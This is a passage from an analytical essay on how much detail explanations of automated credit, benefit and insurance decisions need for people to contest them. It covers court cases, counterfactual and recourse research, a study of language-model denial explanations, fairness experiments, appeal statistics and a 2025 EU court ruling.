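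The court asked for only moderate detail in the notice itself. If an assessor had seen for herself that someone had become better at dressing and expressing himself, she only had to state that as the reason for the cut. If she had relied on another person's comments or on documents, she had to explain what they were, because otherwise the participant could not tell what to dispute. This standard is close to level 2, since it covers the factor and the source of the information. Both sides agreed that the state did not have to attach the evidence.

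Participants needed much more information to challenge a budget at a hearing. The assessor scored each participant's abilities and behavior in a booklet of about 20 pages, then copied the scores onto worksheets by hand and added them up. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let participants look at specific questions and answers but did not let them copy the booklet or use it at a hearing, partly because its publisher wanted it kept confidential. Winmill held that this violated due process, because participants could not prove an error in a booklet that the hearing officer would not see. He suggested disclosing only the relevant pages, under an order to keep them private. As Congress did with credit in 1976, he gave everyone a short explanation and reserved the scoring records for those who pursued a challenge.

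The two sides settled in 2016, but according to the ACLU of Idaho's page on *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state has yet to replace the system with a fair one, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the work.

### Whether an explanation can prove that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that popular explanation methods cannot give people sufficient grounds to overturn a decision. People often judge an explanation by rules of thumb, such as that similar people should get similar results or that asking for a bigger loan should not improve the chance of approval. An explanation that conflicts with such a rule seems to expose a mistake. The researchers prove that, even if the rule is correct, the conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among cases close to the person's, not necessarily in their own.

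In one example based on German credit records, a model refused an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 marks but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME, which fits a simple model around one case, also reported that a larger loan helped. This looks absurd, but it does not show that the applicant deserved the loan. Perhaps the model should have approved both requests or refused both.

A simplified version of their mathematical counterexample shows how the refusal could be right. Suppose each person has a characteristic *x* between 0 and 1 that equals the true probability of repaying, and the lender approves anyone above 0.5. For values below 0.5, its faulty model predicts twice the true probability:

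| Person | True probability | Model's prediction | Model's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Similar applicant | 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |

The refused applicant could point out that someone almost identical got a loan, even though the lender's mistake was approving that person rather than refusing the applicant.

The researchers prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds a set of conditions under which the model's decision almost never changes. They say less about Shapley values, which many credit explanations depend on. In a footnote, they dismiss one version because it relies on predictions for people very different from the applicant. That objection matters little for an ordinary scorecard, which just adds up points, but the wider conclusion still holds. Novak may learn that his card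 balances lowered his score by exactly 18 points, but he can't tell from this whether people with his balances repay their loans.

The argument is therefore sound, but it sets a high standard by requiring that an explanation alone oblige the lender to reverse its decision. Most people need an explanation to show them where to look. "Delinquent history" doesn't prove whether a refusal was right, but it can lead an applicant to a late payment that isn't hers, and she can then use her bank statements to prove the error. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a nearby error can be a starting point.

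They identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. One is a wrong figure whose correction would change the result. Another is information the model did not consider, which covers cases like those in Idaho. The third is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about one person. If 30 out of 100 such models would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse her, at least 30 must be wrong about her, whichever answer is correct.

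That 30% is the minimum chance that a model drawn at random from the group would misjudge her. It is not the chance that her refusal was wrong, because if she would in fact have defaulted, all 70 models that refused her were correct. The models' disagreement does show that her result depended partly on an arbitrary choice, and a lender might reasonably send such cases to an employee. No level on the scale includes this information, since the lender would have to train the other models to get it.

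Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave out discrimination cases, in which an explanation can prove more. If an accurate attribution showed that a lender had counted an applicant's marital status against her, the refusal would be unlawful even if she would not have repaid the loan.

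## Telling people what would have changed the outcome

Many refusals are correct, and even a person with good grounds to contest one may care more about getting credit than about proving the bank wrong. Either way, it helps to know what would have led to approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving a counterfactual explanation to anyone who receives an automated decision, since a company can do this without revealing how its model works. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused him a loan because his income was £30,000 and would have offered him one at £45,000. They thought this could help him understand the decision, contest it, or change his situation before applying again. But he often needs a different counterfactual to contest the decision than to change his situation.

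### The nearest change that reverses the decision

An income of £1 million would also have got the applicant his loan, but telling him so would not help. The method therefore looks for the smallest change. Write *x* for the person's data, *x′* for an altered version, *f* for the model and *y′* for the result the person wanted. Among all the versions for which f(x′) = y′, the explanation uses the one closest to *x*. To find it, a computer searches for the *x′* that minimizes:

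λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired result, and the program raises λ until *x′* comes close enough to it. The second term is the distance between the real data and the altered data:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of factor *k*, which measures how widely people usually differ on it. Dividing by it lets the program compare pounds with years. The formula also tends to produce explanations that change only a few values, which keeps them short.

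The changes a counterfactual suggests depend heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam scores and race. They then looked for the smallest changes that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With a simple squared distance that ignored differences in scale, the answers included impossible earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. With the formula above, the earlier grades stayed the same and the exam scores changed. For the two black students, the program also changed their race to white, which showed that the model's predictions for them depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race didn't matter.

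Paul Novak scored 165 on his bank's scorecard, and the pass mark is 200. Card balances earned him 20 points out of a possible 60. If he paid his cards down until he earned 38 points, the average for people just above the pass mark, his total would be 183 and the bank would refuse him again. Matching that group's average for length of credit history as well would bring him only to 198. With the full 60 points for card balances and no other change, he would have 205 and get the card. "Card balances" is an accurate reason, but he can't tell from it how much he would have to pay down to be approved. A counterfactual could give him a usable target, such as "With card balances below $500 and nothing else different, we would have approved you."

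Novak's scorecard also shows that there is no neutral way to decide which change is nearest. He needs 35 more points, and measured in points, gaining them all from card balances is as large a change as gaining them from several factors. The bank has to decide whether owing $1,000 less is a bigger change than making one fewer application. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that lenders usually settle such questions from their own data. Based on its data, one lender may treat a year in a job as equivalent to $5,000 of income, while another may treat it as equivalent to $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same person different explanations, and neither figure reflects how hard the changes would be for that person.

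### Changes a person can make

The nearest change that would have altered the outcome may be one that nobody can make, such as becoming younger, or one that few people would attempt. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) gives the example of telling someone with a high school diploma to get a master's degree in order to qualify for a loan.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore limit the search to changes that are open to the person. Their program solves this problem:

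minimize cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

Here *a* is a set of changes, and A(x) contains every such set that this person could make. For example, age cannot change, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and the number of credit cards must be a whole number. The method works for linear models, which add up weighted factors as a scorecard does. If the problem has no solution, this proves that nothing the person can do will lead to approval while the lender keeps the same model.

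Ustun and colleagues want lenders to add to the adverse action notice a list of ways the applicant could get credit, which they call a flipset. In their illustration, a refused applicant could cut her credit cards from five to three, reduce her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

Whether such a list exists depends partly on how the lender built its model. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers, varying a setting that controls how many factors a model keeps. Keeping fewer factors had little effect on accuracy, but it left some people with no route to approval. Among those who still had one, the median person had to shift at least one factor by 20 percentiles relative to other customers when the model kept the most factors, and by 39 when it kept the fewest. One obstacle was a factor that recorded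 whether a customer had ever defaulted on a loan, which nobody can undo. The researchers suggest replacing it with a record of recent defaults.

Another test left everyone under 35 out of the training data, to imitate a lender with few young customers. The median young adult then had to shift a factor by 66 percentiles to be approved, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone. A better-worded notice would not have helped those applicants much.

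### When an applicant follows the advice

Barocas and colleagues object that a model's factors do not correspond neatly to things people do. An applicant who learns that he needs a higher income could look for a better job, ask for a raise or work longer hours, but each would affect the rest of his application differently. If the lender also counts time in the current job, he may still be rejected after taking a new job with the required salary, because his time in the job goes back to zero. If he waits for a raise instead, he may need less extra income than he was told, because his time in the job grows while he waits.

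This could easily happen to Novak. Time in his job earned him 40 points and is his one strength, so a list of reasons against him would not mention it. Suppose he takes a better-paid job to clear his cards faster. The full 60 points for card balances would bring his total to 205 only if he kept the 40 for time in his job. If he loses more than 5 of those 40 by moving, the bank will refuse him again, even though he did what it suggested. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that short lists have this problem and propose adding the factors that must stay the same, or setting targets with a margin.

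Researchers have also tried to predict the side effects of acting on such advice. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) describes a shift from finding the smallest change to a person's data that would have altered the outcome to finding the easiest action that would work, given its effects on other factors. To find that action, a lender needs to know how one factor affects another and, preferably, what each applicant finds difficult. Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in this, because to give truly personal advice a lender would have to ask about the applicant's health, family and career plans, and few people would want their bank to have that information.

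The model may also change before the applicant reapplies. Lenders retrain their models when the economy or their customers change, so an applicant who spends a year reducing her debts may face a different pass mark. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a company could agree by contract to give the person the desired result if she meets the stated terms within a set period. This would make the advice much more valuable, but lenders would be more cautious about giving it because they would bear the risk of a recession in the meantime.

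Finally, a lender sets interest rates as well as approving or refusing loans, so it has to choose which outcome to explain. Barocas and colleagues warn that the lender could explain how to qualify for the loan that earns it the most. An applicant who follows that advice may never learn what she would have needed for a cheaper loan.

### Listed factors that cannot change the result

American lenders do not have to provide counterfactuals, and many choose their reasons by feature attribution instead. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often those reasons point to a way of getting approved. Their score for a factor is the share of possible changes to that factor alone that would lead to approval:

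μⱼ(x) = Pr( f(x + a) = approval | a ∈ Aⱼ(x) )

Aⱼ(x) contains the changes the person could make to factor *j*, along with any automatic effects on other factors. In the paper's example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor applies for credit. The model would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works and scores 1. Age scores 0 because she cannot change it.

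Cheon and colleagues trained models on three public credit datasets and explained every refusal with up to four factors. The table gives their results for gradient-boosted models and the SHAP attribution tool, as shares of the people refused.

| Dataset | No change would work | One factor is enough | Only joint changes work | SHAP listed no factor that is enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity credit (FICO) | 53.1% | 25.3% | 21.6% | 82.3% |
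| German credit | 11.8% | 68.2% | 20.0% | 99.1% |
| Kaggle credit data | 11.5% | 76.0% | 12.5% | 43.3% |

The last column makes SHAP look worse than it is. In the home equity data, about three-quarters of refused applicants had no single factor that would have been enough to change the outcome, so no explanation could have listed one. SHAP listed a sufficient factor for 70% of those who did have one. In the German data it did so for about 1%, largely because the model relied on many factors that people cannot change. Leaving those factors out of the explanations helped, but 67% of the German explanations still had no sufficient factor.

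The direction and amount of a change matter as well. Using a more detailed version of the Kaggle data, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant who was using 99% of her available credit. The model would have approved her at 66% but refused her at 55%. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month, and the only change in income that would have led to approval was a drop of at least $581. Nobody who read "credit utilization" or "monthly income" on a notice would guess either of these results. Fewer than 7% of the explanations included even one factor that was sufficient, kept working past a threshold, and worked in the direction people would expect. Most lenders could avoid such results by requiring their models to treat more income as better, as Nair and colleagues recommend.

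Cheon and colleagues would list only the factors that could lead to approval on their own. If a person has no way to get approved, they suggest withholding the explanation and notifying the developers or a regulator. An American lender could not lawfully withhold it, because refused applicants have a right to the principal reasons, including those they cannot change. Telling applicants that no change they could make would be enough seems better than telling them nothing, because it would save them wasted effort and might give them a reason to question the model.

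### Explanations of denials by language models

Language models now write many explanations of decisions made by fixed rules. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested whether a person could act on these explanations. The study covers 141,750 explanations by 20 models for decisions under seven rule systems. Three apply simplified federal rules on food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the other four control access to documents and software. Because the rules alone made each decision, a program could work out exactly which changes would have reversed each denial.

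In one case, a family applying for public housing has net assets above the $100,000 limit and owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars the family. The model Gemma-4-12B correctly wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family reduced its assets and applied again, the agency would turn it down because of the home.

One true reason fails here because the two bars are independent. Write R₁, R₂ and so on for the sets of facts that are each enough to cause the denial, and *C* for the facts that the explanation cites and the applicant may change. Changing the cited facts can reverse the decision only if:

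C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every *i*

The explanation has to include at least one fact from every set. For the family, R₁ is the assets and R₂ is the home, so an explanation that cites only the assets misses R₂. One reason is enough when all the sets share a fact, as in one of the software systems, where every reason involved the user's role. In the other six, no single reason was enough for at least 95% of the denials that had several reasons.

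Arunkumar sampled 420 denials, half with one reason and half with several, and had each model write five explanations per denial under each version of the instructions. (The larger models explained only the denials with several reasons.) An explanation passed if some change to the facts it cited would have led to approval of the same request. The standard instructions asked for two to four sentences for an official log. On the denials with several reasons, small open models, which anyone can download, had pass rates from 23% to 70%. Four mid-sized open models scored between 44% and 97%, and five commercial models between 92% and 99%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol at the top.

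The gap widened as the reasons multiplied. The table shows average pass rates.

| Independent reasons for the denial | Small models, standard instructions | Small models, asked for every rule | Commercial models, standard instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 84% |

Adding one sentence to the instructions to ask for every rule raised the overall pass rates of the 14 open models that had scored below 90% by 14 to 61 percentage points. The commercial models gained at most 5 points because they had little room to improve. The explanations became longer, and most of the small models cited more facts irrelevant to the denial. Letting models reason before they answered also raised the pass rates of four open models, from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%.

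Asking three small models to tell the person exactly what would need to change made almost no difference. Giving them a list of every reason, which a program had worked out from the rules, raised their average pass rate to 95%. An agency that already has its rules in software could do the same. Giving the model the rules themselves is also essential. Without them, the pass rate of the best open model, Gemma-4-31B, fell from 97% to 58%, and from 100% to 15% on public housing.

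An agency that checked only whether the explanations were true would miss most of the failures. Of the explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% would still have led to a refusal if the applicant had acted on them. When Arunkumar asked other language models to rate whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave high marks to between 84% and 89% of the explanations, and those marks did little to predict which ones would work. GPT-6 Luna did far better when asked whether acting on the explanation would succeed. It rated an explanation that worked above one that failed about 97% of the time.

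The pass rates are generous because an explanation could pass without stating the change that would work. When the three small models were asked what the person should change, their advice worked as written only 17% to 21% of the time. However, the study treats every combination of facts as equally likely, so it does not show how many real applicants face several bars at once.

### What a norm of four reasons leaves out

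Lenders now normally follow the CFPB's comment that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Arunkumar points out that a notice can follow this advice and still leave the applicant with no way to succeed. In the tested denials with four or more independent reasons, the smallest change that would have reversed the decision involved 4.5 facts on average, so a list of four would often have been too short.

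The problem is most serious for decisions made by fixed rules, as in public benefits. Regulation B does not cover a housing agency's decisions about who gets a home, but lenders can use fixed rules too. Suppose a bank rejects anyone with a recent bankruptcy, an income below its minimum, an unverified address, an account in collection or less than a year of credit history. An applicant who fails all five tests needs to hear about all five. Each was enough for a refusal, so each is arguably a principal reason, and the official comments require the bank to disclose every principal reason. The comment about four reasons is only advice and should not limit the list.

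A scorecard is different because strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another. A large enough improvement in Novak's card balances would be enough, even if he didn't correct his other three weaknesses. Telling him how much improvement he needs would therefore help him much more than giving him a fifth or sixth reason. FinRegLab's tests are consistent with this, since improving the four inputs that SHAP picked seldom led to approval.

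Lenders could therefore keep giving four reasons for scored decisions and, for decisions made by rules, list every rule that blocks approval. If that makes the notice too long, the lender should at least warn the applicant with a sentence such as "Correcting these items may not be enough for approval." Arunkumar similarly recommends that explanations of benefit decisions name every reason or state that more than one applies.

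### Contesting a decision or complying with it

Recourse can help people contest decisions because it shows them what to check. Wachter and colleagues note that a person who wants to correct her data may face thousands of entries without knowing which ones affected the decision. If a lender tells her that it would have approved her with an income of £45,000, she can check the income it recorded and see how large an error would have to be to change the decision.

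Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* that people need a dependable way to reverse unfavorable decisions, whether made by algorithms or bureaucracies, if they are to plan their lives and trust institutions. On this view, a person needs some way to get the decision reversed, which could be an appeal or a change in her finances. Some people will sensibly prefer to change their finances, because an appeal takes time and may fail. Someone who needs a car next month may find it easier to pay off a credit card.

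Advice about what to change is risky because it takes the original decision for granted. Suppose one of the late payments in Novak's file belongs to a stranger and lowered his score by 40 points. Deleting it would bring his score to 205, and so would paying off his card balances. A program limited to changes he can make will leave out past payments, since nobody can undo one, and advise him to pay off his cards. He does so and gets his credit card. The stranger's late payment stays in his file and may make his next loan more expensive, but he has no reason to look for it because the advice worked.

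The same thing can happen when the rule is at fault. Cherry, whom Amoco refused a gasoline card in the 1970s, would have got it with a better-rated ZIP code. Few people would move house for a gasoline card, so a program designed to find easy changes would probably have suggested something else. If the explanation hadn't mentioned her address, she would have had no reason to sue. Barocas and colleagues object more generally that a counterfactual chosen because it is easy to act on can hide that a decision depended mostly on something like race, and can lead people to believe that the result was within their control.

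Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, go further and argue that explanations should aim at understanding instead of recourse. That seems too strong, because Novak could understand the scorecard perfectly and still want to know how far to pay down his cards. *From Explanation to Recommendation* draws a more useful distinction by treating recourse as a recommendation, which should be judged by the real opportunities it gives people, rather than as an explanation of what happened. A lender that accepts this distinction can recommend a change and still give the reasons for its decision.

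Telling people what would have changed the outcome also requires a different search for each purpose. Wachter and colleagues use a formula that changes one factor and holds the others fixed. This is a weakness in advice about jobs and incomes, which often change together. Wachter and colleagues defend it as a sensible way to look for errors, since a credit bureau can get one entry wrong without affecting the rest. To help an applicant contest a decision, the lender should therefore let the search change any factor, including past payments, age and address, and should state the values it used. To help her qualify next time, the lender should search only for changes she can make, and account for their effects on other factors.

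Novak's notice could do both in a few lines: "Our records show two late payments. With only one, we would have approved you. If both are yours, we would also have approved you with card balances below $500, as long as your time in your job still counts in full."

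## What people do with reasons: experiments and appeal rates

Novak's two-part notice would help him only if he read it, understood it and challenged the late payment that wasn't his. Researchers who test explanations on people measure three outcomes: whether people feel fairly treated, whether they understand the decision, and whether they spot or overturn a wrong one. Nearly all the evidence is about whether people feel fairly treated, but a right to contest depends on whether they can spot or overturn a wrong decision.

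### Feeling fairly treated

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, asked people in Britain about invented cases, such as a refused loan or an expensive car insurance quote. The researchers wrote four kinds of explanation: feature attributions, counterfactuals, descriptions of a similar past customer, and statistics about people of the same age, sex or occupation. Participants then rated statements such as "The decision-making process was fair".

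In one online experiment, 325 people each saw only one kind of explanation throughout, or none, and the kind of explanation made little difference to their ratings. In another, 65 people saw all four kinds applied to the same person, and they rated the decision as less fair when the explanation described a similar customer than when it was counterfactual. Most refused applicants get one letter from one lender, so the first experiment is probably the better guide to their reactions.

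Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022), in *There Is Not Enough Information*, varied the amount of information instead. They told 397 people, nearly half of them students, that a company had refused someone a home loan. Each participant saw one of four explanations, each containing everything in the one before it. The ratings run from 1 to 5, and "informational fairness" means how adequate participants thought the information was.

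| What participants saw | Informational fairness | Trustworthiness | Wanted more information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusal only | 2.71 | 3.01 | 79% |
| Also every factor, with the applicant's values | 2.93 | 3.10 | 46% |
| Also a ranking of the factors by importance | 3.30 | 3.43 | 37% |
| Also three changes that would each have led to approval | 3.68 | 3.51 | 22% |

More detail raised both ratings, but the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. So a list of everything the lender looked at, even with the figures, was not reliably better than no explanation. One participant objected that the list didn't show which factors had helped and which had hurt. An American notice is clearer on this point because it lists only factors that counted against the applicant.

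In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) had 267 participants read that a bank had refused a loan to someone called Kim. The researchers varied whether Kim got an explanation, whether an employee checked cases the system was unsure about, and whether Kim could contest the result. Explanations improved ratings of the information, and a right to contest improved ratings of the procedure. The employee's check had no detectable effect on either.

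Participants who saw an explanation did not value the right to contest any more than those who saw none. This is surprising, since people need to know the reasons for a decision before they can argue against it. But participants did not have to contest a decision themselves, so they may not have thought about what Kim would need to contest one.

An appeal did not make people feel that Kim had much of a say, either. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's chance to express views at −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 if Kim could object and send more information, and −0.65 if a human would decide again.

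People generally prefer a human reviewer. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that this is because they expect a human to be easier to influence. In its online study, people who wanted more control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. This preference does not show that human reviewers correct more mistakes. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed policy submissions and found that few submissions considered whether review procedures designed for human decisions would suit algorithmic ones.

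### Reasons that contain no information

Fairness ratings would be more useful if people gave low marks to empty explanations. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested whether they do, with 4,250 people in Germany. Participants read letters refusing a daycare place, a university place and an asylum seeker's request to move to another city. Some letters gave no reason, and some said only that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations". Others stated the general rule, and the most specific letters also gave either the cause of the refusal or what would have changed it. Half the participants read that a machine had decided, and half saw a human signature.

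The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the average fairness rating, on a 7-point scale, compared with no reason.

| Reason in the letter | Machine decided | Human decided |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| The general rule | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| The rule and what would have changed the result | 1.10 | 0.74 |
| The rule and the cause of the refusal | 1.22 | 0.82 |

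People clearly preferred reasons about the individual case. But a sentence that would fit any refusal still raised ratings a quarter as much as a specific cause did when a machine decided, and nearly half as much when a human did. When a human refused someone a university place, the generic sentence did about as well as the specific reasons. An authority that cared only about these ratings could get much of the improvement by using boilerplate.

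### Understanding the decision

Researchers usually measure understanding by asking people whether they understand, not by testing them. Yurrita and colleagues estimated that explanations accounted for 29% of the variation in how thorough people thought the information was, but 7% of the variation in whether they thought it would help Kim, the applicant, understand the decision, after allowing for the other things the study varied. Some participants worried that more information would be harder to follow. A better test would ask people to predict whether a slightly different application would succeed.

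Newer studies that compare kinds of explanation still rely on people's opinions. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) examines how laypeople judge explanations that contrast a decision with an alternative or select only a few causes. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) reports that people prefer longer explanations to shorter ones for the same loan decision.

In one of its scenarios, a bank refuses a loan to Cora, who is 57. The shorter explanation is that the bank would have refused her even if she had asked for only $1,397. The longer one adds "because your Age is 57". Participants had to choose which was more useful to the customer. For an American borrower, the added words might be grounds for a discrimination complaint, but participants weren't asked whether they had noticed that.

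### Spotting a wrong decision

None of these experiments measured whether the person affected found or overturned a wrong decision. Yurrita and colleagues called the connection between explanations and contesting underexplored. Before their main study, they asked 58 people to choose, from five explanations, the two that would best help someone contest a refused home loan. Participants most often chose the one that combined each factor's influence with the changes needed for approval, which received 29% of the choices. Nearly half said they would want to contest the factors or their weights. These answers are useful for designing a notice, but they are participants' predictions about what would help.

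In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants judged a hiring decision more unfair when the explanation was openly discriminatory than when it cited the applicant's experience or when they got no explanation. So they could recognize an unlawful reason when they saw one. But as the study acknowledges, employers who discriminate rarely admit it, so this was an easy test.

Some comments in the other studies show how detail can prompt an objection. One of Binns and colleagues' participants saw that existing debts had counted "minus 7" against a borrower and thought this was disproportionate. That objection requires level 4 detail, because people can't dispute a weight they don't know. Another participant approved of a refusal because the explanation told the applicant how he could have got the loan. If explanations like that make people more willing to accept refusals, they may accept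 wrong ones too, and this would look like a success in a study that measured only fairness.

The usual design also prevents participants from finding errors of fact, because they read about a stranger and know only what the researchers tell them. If the letter gave Kim's income as £20,000, no participant could object that it was really £30,000.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) recorded behavior in an experiment on parole, but the participants played the officials who grant or deny it. The results therefore concern the people making decisions rather than those affected by them.

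### Appeals against health insurers

Some of the largest public records of real appeals come from HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace where Americans buy their own health insurance. KFF, a health policy research organization, reports in *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) that insurers there denied 19% of claims for in-network care in 2024, or about 85 million. Customers appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, about three in every thousand. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials, though its totals work out to 63%. By either figure, customers won about a third of their appeals.

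Insurers also report why they denied claims. "Other" made up 36% of the recorded reasons and administrative problems 25%. Excluded services accounted for 13%, missing authorizations or referrals for 9%, and lack of medical necessity for 5%.

These records can't show whether customers seldom appeal because insurers give them vague reasons. In reports to the government, insurers use "other" for every reason without a category of its own. The letter to the customer may still have been specific, just as a mortgage lender can use the code "other" for a precise reason. The percentages also count reasons rather than claims, and one claim can have several. They cover only plans that insurers still offered in 2026, 57% of those on sale in 2024.

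More importantly, insurers report denial reasons for each plan but appeals only for the company as a whole, so nobody can use these records to check whether a specific reason makes people more likely to appeal or to win. Insurers will soon have to report more, including reasons for out-of-network denials, but the additions KFF lists would not link reasons to appeals. The figures also don't separate automated denials from those made by employees.

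The low appeal rate overstates how many people give up. Some denied claims are duplicates, and if a doctor files a new claim and the insurer pays it, the original still counts as denied. In a 2023 KFF survey that counted people rather than claims, one in ten insured adults who had a problem with their insurance filed a formal appeal.

That is still a small share, and vague reasons are only one possible explanation. In the same survey, 40% of people thought they had the right to take a dispute to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and among marketplace customers 34% did. Customers sought this outside review for only about 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld. Others may miss a deadline, decide that a small bill isn't worth the effort, or fear trouble with an insurer they depend on. A more specific reason would not remove any of these obstacles.

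The success rate is no better a measure of how many denials were wrong. As with Idaho's budget reviews, people who appeal probably have better cases than most, and some win because they send medical records that the insurer hadn't seen. The figures do show that insurers reversed about 90,000 denials in one year after customers challenged them.

### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out how much detail people need, researchers should plant errors in some decisions, vary how specific the explanation is, and count how many participants find the errors. Each participant would apply for a loan with documents such as a pay slip and a credit report, and receive a refusal with an explanation at one of levels 1 to 4. Unlike Kim's readers, they would have documents to check the explanation against.

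Half of the refusals would be correct, and each of the others would contain a known error. Some would be based on the wrong income, some would give too few points for the right income, and some would follow a rule that ignored a relevant fact in the documents. Level 2 should be enough to reveal the wrong income, but the wrong points should not show until level 4. A separate group could receive plausible but false reasons like those Citibank's employees invented.

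Researchers would have to count the planted errors that people fix separately from the correct refusals that they challenge. Suppose 1,000 people receive level 1 letters and 1,000 receive level 2 letters, and 200 refusals in each group are wrong. With level 1, people challenge 40 wrong refusals and 160 correct ones. With level 2, they challenge 120 wrong refusals and 80 correct ones. Both groups make 200 challenges, so their appeal rates are identical, but the level 2 group challenges three times as many wrong refusals and half as many correct ones.

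Participants should earn money for a successful challenge and have to spend time on every challenge. Letting some object with one click and requiring others to complete a long form would separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the effort. Some participants should also have an adviser. Huang and Grote count a decision as contestable even if the person needs an expert's help to interpret the information. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects’ Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), people asked for help both to understand decisions and to contest them.

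The experiment could be run with about 2,300 people, roughly half the number in Henning and Langenbach's study. By a standard calculation, detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of errors that people catch would require about 290 people whose refusals contain planted errors for each kind of letter. The total assumes four kinds of letter and an equal number of people with correct refusals. Testing several kinds of error separately, or adding advisers and longer forms, would require more people.

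A lender or insurer could then randomly vary how much detail its real letters give. It could not ethically plant errors in customers' files, so independent auditors would have to look for existing ones. They should check a random sample that includes people who never complained, because otherwise the study would count every unnoticed error as a correct decision.

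## How much detail European and newer American laws require

No experiment has settled how much detail people need to contest an automated decision, but in February 2025 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), ruled that people can require a company to explain such a decision well enough for them to challenge it. The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which applies to decisions about jobs, insurance and benefits as well as credit.

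### A refused phone contract

The CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, identified as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

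The agency had given CK only a score and a statement that it had given certain sociodemographic data about her "equal weighting". The score was good, and the agency's information indicated that her credit standing was very good, yet the agency had told the phone operator that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce that decision. The city refused because it thought the agency had done enough, although the agency had told her nothing more since the decision. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her.

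The expert said CK should get the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex, along with the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the exact ranges within which different data earn the same value. To let her check this information, the agency should also give her a list of the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. This amounts to level 5, which is enough to recompute the decision, plus other people's results. The Vienna court thought she needed all of this to find out whether the explanation was true, and it already had signs that the explanation was false. It asked the CJEU whether she had a right to this much detail.

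### What the company must explain

The CJEU gave her a right to less than that. A company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The judges reasoned that the explanation is meant to help people use their GDPR rights to respond to an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

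The judges also said that a company cannot explain a decision by simply handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company may not refuse to explain because its system is too complicated. For a credit profile like CK's, the judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how much the result would have differed if her data had been different.

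| Level of detail | What CK can demand after the ruling |
|---|---|
| 1. The factors | Yes, she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used |
| 2. The values | Yes, but through her separate right to see her own data |
| 3. What change would have altered the outcome | A national court may treat this as a sufficient explanation |
| 4. Points or weights | Only if a court or regulator decides that she should have them |
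| 5. Everything needed to recompute the result | The same, and a bare formula would not count as an explanation |

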